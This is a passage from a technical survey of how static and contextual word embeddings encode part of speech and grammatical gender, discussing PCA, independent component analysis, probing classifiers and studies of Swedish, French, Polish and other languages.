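Running a separate weighted PCA on each word class gave the best results of the four reductions for noun similarity, but by far the worst for matching verbs to nouns. The matching probably suffers because the PCA on verbs drops directions that the PCA on nouns keeps. "Decide" then loses part of what it had in common with "decision", and rebuilding the vector can't restore it. Separating the classes without weighting the words, or weighting without separating, lowered the verb-to-noun score by only about 0.03.

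On noun similarity, separate PCAs beat a single one by 0.057 with weighting but by only 0.006 without it. Weighting helps a PCA on nouns because it makes the PCA fit common nouns best, and the test consists mostly of common words. But it makes a single PCA worse, probably because very frequent words of other classes take up the leading components. The noun scores are therefore weak evidence that nouns need directions of their own. The evidence is stronger for verbs and adjectives, where separate PCAs did better with or without weighting.

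The labels in the training text may have made the classes more distinct than they are in an ordinary embedding table, where the noun and verb "run" share one row.

### Many columns, few directions

In *Redefining part-of-speech classes with distributional semantic models*, Kutuzov, Velldal and Øvrelid (2016) tested how many dimensions of a word vector a classifier needs to predict part of speech. They trained 300-dimensional word2vec vectors on the British National Corpus, about 98 million words of English. They then ranked the dimensions by how strongly each varied with part of speech across 1,564 words that have one main part of speech. A logistic regression reached an accuracy of 38% with the two best dimensions and 51% with three. Accuracy levelled off only at around 100 dimensions, even though they measured it on the training words.

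Kutuzov and colleagues conclude that the information is spread over at least a hundred components. They use "components" to mean raw columns, not principal components. The number of columns needed could differ in another training run because word2vec's columns have no fixed orientation.

The classifier itself uses far fewer directions in the embedding space, at most 13. It computes a weighted sum for each of 14 parts of speech, and only the differences between these sums affect its choice. Each direction can combine all 300 columns, which is why a few columns are not enough. So the study shows that the directions for part of speech don't line up with individual columns. It doesn't show that part of speech takes up a hundred dimensions. Ranking the columns one at a time may also miss some that help only in combination. *Intrinsic Probing through Dimension Selection* (2020) searches for sets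 of columns instead.

In language models, the raw columns are not completely arbitrary. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, studied the inner layers of 12 models, but not the embedding tables. They matched each linguistic feature, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, to the single column that correlated with it best, then rotated the vectors at random and repeated the matching. The original columns matched the features consistently better than the rotated ones, but clearly worse than the best rotation they could find. When they matched the columns of one model to those of another, the advantage was also small, with an average correlation of 0.27 before rotation and 0.25 after.

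Kutuzov and colleagues also ran a version of their experiment in which every word in the training text was labelled with its part of speech. On the 10,000 most frequent words, a logistic regression using all the columns scored 0.98 (on a scale from 0 to 1) for 16 parts of speech, compared with 0.22 for the best single column. They had repeated each word in proportion to its frequency, so copies of the same word could appear in both the training and test data, which would raise the score. The 0.91 they found on 17,000 less frequent words is a fairer figure. Many of the errors were on words with mixed uses. For example, the classifier labelled the noun "starboard" as an adjective, and the word often comes before another noun, as an adjective would.

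When they instead sorted the 10,000 words into 16 groups by k-means, without using the labels, the groups agreed only moderately with the parts of speech, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They call this "very poor" and explain that words tend to group by meaning when nothing directs the method towards grammar. The score is poor compared with the classifier's, but well above chance.

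### Gender that nearest neighbours miss

If grammatical gender is a small part of what a vector encodes, a word's nearest neighbour may have a different gender even though a classifier can recover gender perfectly. *Intrinsic Subspace Evaluation of Word Embedding Representations* (Yaghoobzadeh and Schütze, 2016) demonstrates this with an artificial language.

The language has ten nouns and ten adjectives, with five feminine and five masculine words in each group. Each of these 20 words is also randomly assigned to one of five inflection classes, which stand for the sets of endings that words take in many languages. Every sentence has three words. The first shows whether the middle word is a noun or an adjective, and the last marks either the middle word's gender or its inflection class, with equal probability.

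Yaghoobzadeh and Schütze generated 100,000 sentences, computed embeddings with six methods and trained a linear support vector machine to tell feminine from masculine nouns. They then tested it on the adjectives, and repeated the experiment ten times with new random classes. The classifier made no errors with any of the six methods, so the same direction separated feminine from masculine for both nouns and adjectives.

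Two of the methods were also tested on whether each word's nearest neighbour had the same gender. It had the wrong gender in 29% of cases for vectors of weighted counts of neighbouring words and in 25% for vectors from a small language model. Error rates were lower, at 16% and 14%, for analogies, in which subtracting a masculine noun from a feminine one and adding a masculine adjective should give a feminine adjective.

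A short calculation accounts for the nearest-neighbour errors. The weighting of the counts gives more importance to rare neighbours, and each of the five class markers is rarer than either gender marker. Two words that differ only in gender are therefore closer than two words that differ in inflection class or part of speech. A feminine noun will have a masculine nearest neighbour if none of the other four feminine nouns is in its class but at least one of the five masculine nouns is. The probability of this is

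$$\left(\tfrac45\right)^4\left(1-\left(\tfrac45\right)^5\right)\approx0.28,$$

which is close to the 29% and 25% that they observed. In these cases the neighbour matches the word in everything except gender, and the vectors still contain the gender of both.

In a real language, words differ in many more ways than this, so gender could have even less influence on distances. The effect should be weaker for a property that accounts for more of the variation, which fits Kutuzov and colleagues' results for part of speech. On their 1,564 English words, a nearest-neighbour classifier was right 91.3% of the time, compared with 93.8% for logistic regression.

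Yaghoobzadeh and Schütze found a larger gap when they used embeddings trained on web pages to predict the types, such as "politician" or "food", of about 60,000 named things. Depending on the embedding method, a classifier with a hidden layer scored between 61.6 and 66.2, while copying the types of the nearest neighbour scored between 44.0 and 57.1. The two tests also ranked the methods differently, with ordinary word2vec first by nearest neighbour but third with the classifier. A plot of which words are close together is therefore a poor guide to which properties a classifier can recover.

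### Independent component analysis

PCA puts properties with little variance last. *Independent component analysis* (ICA) ignores variance and looks for directions along which the words have an unusual distribution. Engineers developed it for problems such as recovering individual voices from recordings that each contain a mixture of them.

Musil and Mareček (2024) describe independent component analysis in *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings*. The procedure first centres the vectors, as PCA does. It then divides the scores on each principal component by their standard deviation, a step called *whitening*, so that every direction has a variance of 1. Finally, it searches for directions along which the scores look least like a bell curve. A sum of many independent quantities tends towards a bell curve, so the scores should look more like one along a direction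 that mixes several properties than along a direction for a single property.

One measure of the difference from a bell curve is the *excess kurtosis*. For scores $z$ with mean 0 and variance 1, it is

$$\kappa=\text{mean}(z^4)-3,$$

which is 0 for a bell curve and far from 0 for many other shapes.

In the earlier example with axes for topic, part of speech and gender, whitening gives all three axes a variance of 1. If topics follow a bell curve, the topic axis has $\kappa=0$. Gender takes only the values 1 and −1, so $z^4$ is always 1 and $\kappa=-2$. After whitening, part of speech also takes only these two values, one for nouns and one for adjectives, so its axis has $\kappa=-2$ too. A direction halfway between the part-of-speech and gender axes has $\kappa=-1$, which is closer to a bell curve. The search therefore ends on those two axes, although one had nine times the variance of the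 other before whitening.

ICA also favours different sizes of category. Suppose a share $p$ of the words have one score along a direction and all other words have another. Then

$$\kappa=\frac{1}{p(1-p)}-6.$$

The kurtosis is −2 for a category with half the words and 95 for one with 1% of them. So small categories stand out in ICA, although they have little effect on PCA. However, a category with about 21% of the words has a kurtosis of almost zero, so this measure misses it. Practical versions of ICA usually replace kurtosis with a measure less sensitive to extreme scores, but they also look for departures from a bell curve.

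Unlike PCA, ICA does not rank its components. It starts from random numbers, so two runs differ slightly, though Musil and Mareček found that most components of one run had a clear match in another. It also returns as many components as the user asks for, and some of them may be noise. *Understanding Higher-Order Correlations Among Semantic Components in Embeddings* (2024) points out that real embeddings are not exact mixtures of independent parts, so some dependencies between the components remain.

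### What independent components show

Musil and Mareček applied PCA and ICA to word2vec vectors of 512 numbers, trained mostly on news and parliamentary debates. Along a typical independent component, most words were near zero and a small group stood out at one end. To test whether such groups made sense, they gave people or a language model four words from one end of a component and an intruder from elsewhere, and asked which word didn't belong. Out of 1,024 ends, two per component, GPT-3.5 found the intruder for about 467 with the independent components, 292 with the raw columns and 274 with the principal components. Human annotators, who did not see the principal components, also did better on the independent components than on the raw columns.

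Principal components did no better than raw columns in this test. Musil and Mareček suggest that PCA packs so much information into a few components that most of the rest are noise. The test may also favour narrow themes. If a component separates thousands of verbs from thousands of nouns, four words from its verb end may have nothing in common except being verbs, so an intruder that is also a verb would be hard to spot.

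The independent components were mostly about meaning, with separate ones for various sports, years, percentages, and the surnames of famous people called David. Multiplying each word's scores on a sound component and an animal component picked out "growl", "barking" and "purr". In the news vectors, one component grouped words for people without separating men from women. In vectors trained on Wikipedia, another had "headmistress" and "abbess" at one end and mostly men's names at the other.

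Some independent components seem to be grammatical. *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA* (Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira, 2023) applied independent component analysis separately to English static embeddings and to contextual embeddings from BERT, then paired the components that correlated most. The five best-matched pairs included one labelled "verb" and one labelled "number", though "number" may refer to numerals instead of singular and plural. The paper also compared static embeddings of seven languages. The independent components corresponded well across languages, with words of the same meaning on matching components, while the principal components corresponded much less clearly.

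The same method works on the input table of a recent language model. Liu and Han (2026), in *ICA Lens*, applied it to the 248,320 rows of the table in Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 2B, after scaling every row to the same length. They then looked up the five strongest components of some familiar words and labelled them by hand:

| Word | Labels among its strongest components |
|---|---|
| king | "Royal", "Letter K" |
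| queen | "Royal", "Woman, Female", "Letter Q" |
| father | "Parent", "Men, Male" |
| mother | "Parent", "Woman, Female", "Birth, Pregnancy" |
| actress | "Act", "Film, Movie", "Woman, Female" |

The difference between "king" and "queen" includes spelling as well as gender. The gender difference is also asymmetrical, because "queen" and "actress" have a strong female component while "king" and "actor" have no male component among their top five. Liu and Han label the two ends of a component separately, so "Men, Male" could be the opposite end of "Woman, Female" or a separate component.

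Liu and Han chose these words because they are standard examples, so the results are little evidence of what most components of such a table represent. To get a fairer sample, they drew 150 components at random from all layers of three models. Only five came from input tables. The researchers labelled four of these "kick", "smiley emoji", "where" and "sort", and could not interpret the fifth. Five components are far too few to estimate how common grammatical ones are, but we would expect a method that favours small groups to find components for single words.

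Independent component analysis (ICA) may miss a broad category such as nouns by splitting it into many narrow themes. The "Woman, Female" component concerns female meaning, not grammatical gender.

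## Recovering the grammatical gender of nouns

In several European languages, classifiers can predict a noun's grammatical gender from its static embedding with about 90% accuracy. The information could come from three sources. The first is agreement, since a noun often stands next to articles and adjectives that show its gender. In the invented French counts, "la" and "le" alone were enough to produce a gender component. The second is the noun's spelling, if the embedding method uses it. The third is meaning, because nouns with similar meanings may tend to share a gender. Researchers have tried to separate the three by changing the text used to compute the embeddings, and much of this work is on Swedish.

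Swedish has two genders, uter (also called common gender) and neuter. The article and the adjective both show the gender in "en stor häst" (a big horse), which is uter, and "ett stort äpple" (a big apple), which is neuter. In "hästen" (the horse) and "äpplet" (the apple), the noun's ending shows it. About 71% of Swedish nouns are uter, so a classifier that always guessed uter would be right about 71% of the time.

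### Swedish nouns and the word before them

Basirat and Tang (2018), in *Lexical and Morpho-syntactic Features in Word Embeddings*, took 13,540 uter and 5,518 neuter nouns from a Swedish dictionary. To make the embeddings, they counted how often each word came immediately before each of the others in Wikipedia articles and web news. They rescaled the counts and reduced them to 50 numbers per word by singular value decomposition, which is close to running PCA on the table of counts and keeping the first 50 components.

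They trained linear discriminant analysis and a neural network on part of the nouns and tested both on the rest. For comparison, they did the same for two other distinctions among nouns:

| Distinction | Majority baseline | Linear discriminant analysis | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| uter or neuter | 71.0% | 92.7% | 93.6% |
| common noun or name | 85.5% | 93.4% | 95.2% |
| count noun ("book") or mass noun ("luggage") | 84.0% | 74.8% | 82.8% |

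The neural network can draw curved boundaries, but for gender it scored less than a point higher than the linear method. Gender is therefore linearly recoverable from these vectors, and the reduction to 50 components preserves it. It is unknown whether gender lies along one of the first few components. Basirat and Tang's plots show two clusters with a small overlap, but they made the plots with t-SNE instead of PCA.

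The last row doesn't support their conclusion that the vectors contain almost no information about count and mass nouns. Linear discriminant analysis recognised 76.9% of the mass nouns and 74.3% of the count nouns. A classifier that guessed without any information would average 50% over the two groups, however often it guessed "mass". The overall accuracy of the analysis was below the majority baseline only because count nouns are so much more common than mass nouns that mislabelling a quarter of them greatly lowers the score.

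Tang, now Allassonnière-Tang, and Basirat returned to Swedish gender with 21,162 nouns and only the neural network. Allassonnière-Tang and Basirat (2020), in *Word embedding and neural network on grammatical gender*, varied which neighbouring words the embedding method counted. The table gives the accuracy on nouns that they set aside for choosing the best setting:

| Neighbours counted | 1 word | 2 words | 3 words | 4 words | 5 words |
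|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| before the noun | 93.5% | 88.4% | 87.6% | 78.9% | 78.6% |
| after the noun | 70.9% | 70.9% | 70.5% | 70.8% | 69.5% |
| on both sides | 91.7% | 83.7% | 80.0% | 78.7% | 74.5% |

This is good evidence that agreement is the main source of the gender signal. Swedish articles and adjectives come before the noun, so the word just before it often agrees with it. The words after it seldom do, and predicting gender from vectors built from them worked no better than always answering "uter". Meaning is unlikely to be the source of most of the signal, since the words after a noun also depend on its meaning.

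Accuracy falls as the window widens, mainly because the network misses more neuter nouns. It found 85% of them with one preceding word but only 39% with five. Allassonnière-Tang and Basirat suspect that a wider window adds irrelevant words, such as the article of another noun in the sentence. The length of the vectors may also matter. Every vector had 50 numbers, and a wide window brings in more information about topic, which could fill the leading components and push gender into those the method discards. Allassonnière-Tang and Basirat did not try longer vectors, which would have tested this.

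With the best setting, one preceding word, the network reached 92.0% on a final set of 2,143 nouns. Allassonnière-Tang and Basirat then went through all 171 errors by hand:

| Kind of noun | Errors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| also another part of speech | 100 | "friare", which means both "suitor" and "freer" |
| two meanings with different genders | 10 | "vad", uter as "calf" (of the leg) and neuter as "bet" |
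| mass noun, usually without an article | 22 | "fosfat" (phosphate) |
| mostly in a fixed phrase | 12 | "pistolhot", as in "under pistolhot" (at gunpoint) |
| abstract noun, usually without an article | 10 | "fjärilsim" (butterfly stroke) |
| gender in the text differs from the dictionary | 11 | "tennisracket" |
| same spelling as a name | 6 | "rosengård" (rose garden, also a place) |

Most of these nouns either lack agreeing neighbours or have neighbours that agree with something else. "Sovande" (sleeping) is a neuter noun, but in "en sovande jätte" (a sleeping giant) it is an adjective, and "en" agrees with "jätte". The errors therefore fit the agreement explanation, but they would be stronger evidence if the study had also counted how many correctly classified nouns have two uses or rarely take an article. Neuter nouns made up 30% of the test set but 60% of the errors, which suggests that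 the network defaulted to the more common gender when the context gave little evidence of gender.

Allassonnière-Tang and Basirat also see the separate clusters in their plot as a sign that Swedish gender partly follows meaning. Linguists have indeed found that nouns for people and animals are mostly uter, and that abstract and mass nouns are more often neuter. But these vectors record only which words come before each noun, so the articles alone would produce two clusters even if gender had nothing to do with meaning.

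### Removing articles and endings from the text

A more direct test is to delete the articles and train the embeddings again. Veeman and Basirat (2020), in *An exploration of the encoding of grammatical gender in word embeddings*, did this with the Swedish Wikipedia and fastText. A neural network predicted gender with 91.4% accuracy from embeddings of the original text and 85.6% from embeddings of the text without articles. When they reduced words to their stems, which removes most of the endings that show agreement, accuracy was 84.7%. Always guessing the more frequent gender would give 70%.

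Without the articles, errors increased by two thirds, from 8.6% to 14.4% of the nouns, a fall in accuracy that Veeman and Basirat call dramatic. But the network kept almost three quarters of its advantage over the baseline, so most of the information it needed was still there. Some of that information may come from adjectives such as "stort", and some from spelling, since fastText builds a word's vector partly from pieces of the word, and those pieces were available in every version of the text. The experiment shows that articles contribute, but it can't separate the effect of adjectives from that of spelling.

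Kann removed more of the agreement and used word2vec, which has no access to spelling. The text came from the Wikipedias of nine languages. A program replaced words with their dictionary forms, a step called *lemmatising*. Spanish "la llave bonita" (the beautiful key) becomes "el llave bonito", because the dictionary form of an article or adjective is masculine. Kann trained one set of vectors on the original text, one on fully lemmatised text, one with only the nouns lemmatised and one with only the other words lemmatised. The test nouns named common inanimate things, such as "eye" and "lake", and Kann kept them out of the training set. Kann excluded neuter nouns.

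A neural network predicting the gender of nouns beat the majority baseline by up to 30 points when the surrounding words kept their original forms. It was not significantly better than the baseline in any of the nine languages once those words were lemmatised.

Kann's other experiment used a linear method. It looks for one direction $q$, of length one, along which nouns of the same gender lie close together and nouns of different genders lie far apart. If $S$ is the set of noun pairs with the same gender and $D$ the set of pairs with different genders, the method minimises

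$$\sum_{(v,v')\in S}\big(q\cdot(v-v')\big)^2-\sum_{(v,v')\in D}\big(q\cdot(v-v')\big)^2 .$$

The table shows the rank correlation between the scores of test nouns along this direction and their actual gender:

| Language | Original text | Only nouns lemmatised | Only other words lemmatised | All words lemmatised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| French | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
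| Bulgarian | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Slovak | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Italian | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.03 |
| Romanian | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.14 | 0.09 |
| Russian | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| Hebrew | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Polish | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.15 |

In most of these languages, a single direction separates inanimate nouns by gender fairly well, but this separation almost disappears when the neighbouring words no longer agree with the noun in gender. With the original Spanish text, the five nouns with the most extreme scores at each end all had the expected gender. With fully lemmatised text, four of the five nouns at the masculine end were feminine, including "silla" (chair) and "aldea" (village).

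Kann reports that no correlation differs significantly from zero once the surrounding words are lemmatised, but the Russian correlation is still 0.42, which is large if gender information is supposed to be absent. Case may explain it. Russian "stol" (table, masculine) has the same form as a subject and as an object, while "kniga" (book, feminine) becomes "knigu" as an object. The vector of "stol" therefore reflects both uses and that of "kniga" only one, a difference that could indicate gender even without agreement. Slovak nouns work in a similar way. Bulgarian nouns have lost these case forms, and the correlation there is only 0.02. Lemmatising the nouns as well merges "kniga" and "knigu", and the Russian correlation drops to 0.19. Polish has the same kind of case forms as Russian and doesn't fit this explanation, but its correlations are low throughout, even for the original text.

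### What the letters of a noun reveal

Kann's results don't cover spelling, which in many languages is a very good clue to gender. A neural network that receives only the letters of a noun can predict its gender with about 92% accuracy in French, 88% in German and 96% in Russian, against majority baselines of 56%, 37% and 43%. Spelling is less helpful in Swedish. Nouns in *-het* are usually uter and nouns in *-eri* usually neuter, but there are many exceptions, and linguists generally consider the gender of a Swedish noun hard to predict from its form.

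A high score for fastText in French or Russian is weak evidence that the model learned gender from context, because the noun's ending could have been enough to predict it. The same is true of any language model that splits rare nouns into pieces, since the ending may be a separate piece that the model has seen in many other nouns of the same gender.

### Whether meaning predicts gender

Kann's results suggest that the meaning of inanimate nouns contributes little to recovering their gender. Another approach is to represent meaning with word vectors from a language without grammatical gender. The English vector of "house" can't have picked up the gender of Spanish "casa" from neighbouring articles, because "the" is the same before every noun. *Quantifying the Semantic Core of Gender Systems* (Williams et al., 2019) applies this approach to inanimate nouns in 18 languages with gender. It represents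 their meanings by 50-dimensional fastText vectors from English, Japanese, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Turkish.

Their method, *canonical correlation analysis*, is linear. If $g$ is a list with a 1 for the noun's gender and a 0 for every other gender, and $e$ is the vector of its translation, the method finds the weights $a$ and $b$ that maximise

$$\text{corr}(a^\top g,\; b^\top e)$$

over three quarters of the nouns. Williams and colleagues then computed the correlation on the remaining quarter with the same weights. With only two genders, the weights $b$ point along the same line as linear discriminant analysis would find. To judge significance, they shuffled the genders of the training nouns 100,000 times and repeated the calculation, with a strict correction for testing 90 pairs of languages.

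The correlation was significant for 55 of the 90 pairs. The study tested 18 languages, though the abstract gives 18 as the number with a significant correlation. Slovak, Croatian and Ukrainian had no significant correlation with any of the five sources of meaning, and Slovenian had one only with Chinese. Williams and colleagues suspect that these languages had too few nouns. This is plausible for Croatian and Slovenian, which had fewer than 500 nouns in every pair, but less so for Ukrainian, which had more nouns than Lithuanian in all five.

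So the gender of inanimate nouns is not completely arbitrary in most of these languages. However, even a weak correlation can be significant, especially with several thousand nouns, as there were for French and Russian. The correlation also may not come directly from meaning. French nouns in *-ation* are feminine and mostly refer to actions or results, so their ending could create a link between gender and meaning. Shared spelling could also affect the results with English, because its fastText vectors use five-letter pieces of words, including "ation", and many English words with this ending are spelled the same in French. But it can't explain the results with Chinese or Japanese, and Japanese had the largest number of significant correlations, with 13 of the 18 languages.

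These findings are compatible with Kann's, because a link too weak to raise accuracy noticeably on a small set of test nouns can still be detectable in a larger set. When the test includes nouns for people and animals, embeddings from lemmatised text do predict gender better than the majority baseline (in French, for example, 69% against 56%). Part of that advantage probably comes from words like "queen", whose feminine gender follows from their meaning.

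### Transfer between related languages

Veeman and Basirat tested whether a classifier trained on one language works on another. They used tables for Swedish, Danish and Dutch that other researchers had aligned, so that words with similar meanings have similar vectors in all three. For most purposes, Dutch nouns fall into the same two classes as Swedish and Danish nouns, since masculine and feminine nouns take the same article. The classifier was a neural network with a hidden layer of 600 units, so it could learn a nonlinear boundary. When trained and tested on the same language, it scored between 91.8% and 93.6%.

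Veeman and Basirat compared the transfer scores with the accuracy of random guessing in the proportions of the training language. If a share $p_s(g)$ of the training nouns and a share $p_t(g)$ of the test nouns have gender $g$, this accuracy is

$$\sum_g p_s(g)\,p_t(g).$$

The last column of the table adds the majority baseline, which is higher:

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy | Random guessing | Always "uter" |
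|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish | Swedish | 81.2% | 58.6% | 74% |
| Dutch | Danish | 78.5% | 59.0% | 68% |
| Danish | Dutch | 78.5% | 59.0% | 75% |
| Swedish | Danish | 73.9% | 58.6% | 68% |
| Swedish | Dutch | 73.4% | 62.0% | 75% |
| Dutch | Swedish | 71.3% | 62.0% | 74% |

Every score is above random guessing, and Veeman and Basirat conclude that the three languages encode gender similarly to some degree. Between Swedish and Dutch, though, always answering "uter" would have scored higher in both directions. As with the Swedish mass nouns, this doesn't prove that nothing transferred, but the classifier could have scored above 70% without any information about gender by labelling almost every noun as uter. The accuracy for each gender would show whether it did, but Veeman and Basirat give only the totals.

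The transfer from Danish to Swedish is clearer, but it may not involve a shared direction for gender. Both languages inherited the neuter noun "hus" ("house") from a common ancestor. A classifier that has learned from Danish that words close to "hus" are neuter would also be right about the Swedish word. A better test would use only nouns that have different genders in the two languages. If the classifier predicted the Swedish gender for those nouns, the aligned tables would have to share something more general than vocabulary.

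### Gender in contextual embeddings

Veeman and Basirat predicted the gender of Swedish nouns less accurately from contextual embeddings than from embeddings of the word alone, even though a contextual embedding can include information from the article next to the noun. They used a Swedish version of ELMo, a language model from 2018 that uses recurrent networks. ELMo's bottom layer computes a vector for each word from the word itself, including its letters, and the two layers above it add the context. Accuracy was 93.8% for the bottom layer, 92.1% for the first contextual layer and 91.2% for the second.

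Veeman and Basirat interpret the decline as a sign that information about meaning makes gender harder to recover. But with only about 1,000 nouns in the test set, chance alone moves each score by almost a point either way, so the first drop could easily be due to chance. The comparison also favours the bottom layer. They drew the test set at random from more than 10,000 nouns in sentences, so in that layer the same word could appear in both training and testing with the same vector, as in Bondielli and colleagues' test of Llama's input embeddings. In the higher layers, a word's vector changes with the sentence.

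Giving the model a noun with no sentence around it also keeps the article from supplying the gender. In *What do BERT word embeddings learn about the French language?*, Goliakova and Langlois (2024) entered French words one at a time into ten BERT-type models and recorded the vectors from the last layer. They used only words that a French dictionary lists as only one of noun, adjective or verb, and that the model's vocabulary contains as a single token. This meant that no noun's ending was given to the model as a separate token.

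They did not classify the words in the usual way. For each column of the vectors, they calculated the median for feminine training words, $m^f_j$, and for masculine ones, $m^m_j$. A test word $x$ counts as feminine if it is closer to the feminine medians, that is, if

$$\sum_{j\in C}|x_j-m^f_j|<\sum_{j\in C}|x_j-m^m_j|,$$

where $C$ is a set of columns. They tried 28 sets for each property, including all the columns, those that varied most clearly with the property, and those with the largest weights in a trained classifier. The score for a model is the accuracy of the best set, averaged over five test sets. The same rule served for number and for part of speech, with nouns against all other words, adjectives against all others and verbs against all others:

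| Model | Noun gender | Noun number | Nouns | Adjectives | Verbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlauBERT large | 0.895 | 0.956 | 0.901 | 0.889 | 0.937 |
| FlauBERT small | 0.805 | 0.951 | 0.893 | 0.896 | 0.938 |
| FlauBERT base, with capitals | 0.669 | 0.709 | 0.643 | 0.611 | 0.695 |
| DistilBERT | 0.605 | 0.698 | 0.641 | 0.671 | 0.659 |
| FlauBERT base, lower case | 0.590 | 0.651 | 0.689 | 0.639 | 0.718 |
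| XLM-R large | 0.575 | 0.599 | 0.586 | 0.618 | 0.616 |
| XLM-R base | 0.557 | 0.589 | 0.594 | 0.596 | 0.615 |
| mBERT, with capitals | 0.552 | 0.604 | 0.573 | 0.563 | 0.608 |
| CamemBERT | 0.534 | 0.518 | 0.548 | 0.573 | 0.579 |
| mBERT, lower case | 0.516 | 0.562 | 0.539 | 0.532 | 0.543 |

FlauBERT and CamemBERT are French-only models, while the other models are multilingual. Goliakova and Langlois don't give a baseline, but it was probably close to 0.5. Only 16% of the words for XLM-R base were adjectives, so always answering "not an adjective" would score 0.84. A trained classifier scored just 0.57 on that task, which would be very unlikely unless they had made the two groups equal in size.

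On this reading, half of the models seem to know next to nothing about the gender of French nouns. But the rule is crude. It gives every column in the set the same importance and ignores how the columns vary together. Goliakova and Langlois also trained standard classifiers, and their appendix gives enough figures to work out how logistic regression did with all the columns:

| Model | Gender, median rule | Gender, logistic regression | Number, median rule | Number, logistic regression |
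|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlauBERT large | 0.895 | 0.935 | 0.956 | 0.982 |
| FlauBERT small | 0.805 | 0.891 | 0.951 | 0.991 |
| FlauBERT base, with capitals | 0.669 | 0.759 | 0.709 | 0.814 |
| DistilBERT | 0.605 | 0.706 | 0.698 | 0.821 |
| FlauBERT base, lower case | 0.590 | 0.596 | 0.651 | 0.710 |
| XLM-R base | 0.557 | not reported | 0.589 | 0.741 |

For most of these models, logistic regression recovered a good deal of information that the median rule missed. The clearest case is the number of nouns in XLM-R base, where logistic regression scored 0.741 and the median rule scored 0.589. The gap was similar for telling nouns from other words in FlauBERT base with capitals, at 0.785 against 0.643. A low score under the median rule is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks the information.

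CamemBERT may be a real exception. Logistic regression on its embeddings scored only 0.549 for the gender of adjectives and 0.509 for the number of nouns and adjectives together, which is hardly better than chance. This is odd for a model trained on 138 gigabytes of French. Goliakova and Langlois suspect that the cause is its vocabulary, which splits even fairly common words such as "gaieté" (cheerfulness) into several pieces. The last layer may also be the wrong place to look, or a single word without a sentence may be too unusual an input. They did not examine other layers, so the result doesn't show that CamemBERT lacks information about gender.

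The rule's score can also be inflated, because the researchers chose the best of the 28 sets by its accuracy on the test words. For the gender of adjectives in cased mBERT, the rule scored 0.612, while logistic regression scored 0.470, which is no better than guessing. With only 925 adjectives, the best of 28 sets can score well by chance.

The models are also hard to compare with one another because each had its own set of test words. FlauBERT large had 12,807 nouns and XLM-R only 3,401. FlauBERT small ranked second for noun gender, but its developers describe it as only partly trained and suitable just for debugging, so the ranking is weak evidence of how well a model handles French.

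The high scores for FlauBERT large are still informative because the model saw no article and had no access to the noun's letters, so it must have learned the noun's gender in training. However, as with held-out forms of Polish words, a classifier could get the gender of "tables" from its similarity to "table" if only "tables" was held out.

Gender was also spread over many columns. For noun gender in FlauBERT large, Goliakova and Langlois found that 203 of the 1,024 columns belonged to the best set in all five rounds. Logistic regression on those 203 scored 0.921, almost as much as on all 1,024. In DistilBERT only four columns qualified, and using them alone reduced the score from 0.706 to 0.590. As with part of speech in word2vec, information spread over many columns could still lie along a few directions.

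### Gender in Polish, mostly outside the nouns

In the most recent of these studies, Orzechowska and Baayen used linear discriminant analysis to predict the gender, number and other grammatical categories of Polish words. They describe the accuracies as far above the majority baselines. Polish has three genders, or five if masculine persons, animals and things are counted separately, so the task is harder than in Swedish or French. The main analysis used fastText vectors trained on Wikipedia and a large collection of web pages, and a second used word2vec vectors for 5,936 of the word forms.

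However, few of the words are nouns. The researchers were interested in words that begin with consonant clusters, which in Polish often arise when a verb takes a prefix. Of the 4,545 forms that have a gender, 694 are nouns and 441 are adjectives. Another 2,366 are participles, which, like adjectives, take their gender from the noun they describe. The remaining 1,044 are gerunds such as "chowanie" (hiding), which are always neuter, so recognising a gerund is enough to get its gender right.

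Many Polish forms also have more than one grammatical reading. For example, "chowane" (being hidden) can be neuter singular or a plural form. Orzechowska and Baayen kept only the most frequent reading of each form, but the form's vector reflects all its readings, which probably lowers the accuracy. fastText can also use the endings of participles, so the result for gender doesn't show how well a Polish noun's context reveals its gender.

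## Telling grammatical gender from male and female meaning

The claim that embeddings encode gender can refer to grammatical gender or to male and female meaning. The Swedish, French and Polish studies looked for grammatical gender. The most famous result on gender in embeddings, that "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives roughly "queen", comes from English and concerns male and female meaning. Stereotypes complicate the distinction because a word can be associated with women without referring to them.

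| Word | Grammatical gender | Refers to |
|---|---|---|
| English "queen" | none | women |
| English "nurse" | none | women or men, but associated with women |
| French "reine" (queen) | feminine | women |
| French "table" | feminine | a thing |
| French "sentinelle" (sentry) | feminine | women or men |

A direction that separates "reine" (queen) from "roi" (king) could reflect meaning, grammar or both. The words a study of gender compares therefore largely determine what it measures.

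### The king and queen analogy

The analogy comes from Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*. They examined the input table of a recurrent language model and noticed that pairs of words in the same relation often differ by roughly the same vector. "Apple" minus "apples", for example, is close to "car" minus "cars". To complete "man is to woman as king is to ...", they computed

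$$y=x_{\text{king}}-x_{\text{man}}+x_{\text{woman}}$$

and looked for the word whose vector has the largest cosine with $y$, which was "queen". Gender was only an illustration here. Their 8,000 test questions on grammar covered forms of adjectives, nouns and verbs, and their best vectors answered almost 40% correctly.

Standard software overstates how well such analogies work because it never returns a word from the question. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, removed this restriction for word2vec vectors trained on Google News. Accuracy on a standard set of analogies fell from 74% to 21%, mostly because the closest word was already in the question, as in "man is to king as woman is to king". The vector from "man" to "woman" may point in the right direction but be too short to reach "queen" from "king".

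PCA can also easily miss a small difference between word vectors. *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025) works through an idealised case with four words, "man", "woman", "king" and "queen", that differ only in royalty and gender. The first component is the same for all four words, the second is royalty and the third is gender. If only the first two components are kept, "king" and "queen" have identical vectors. In a real vocabulary, many other properties could come before gender.

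### PCA on matched pairs

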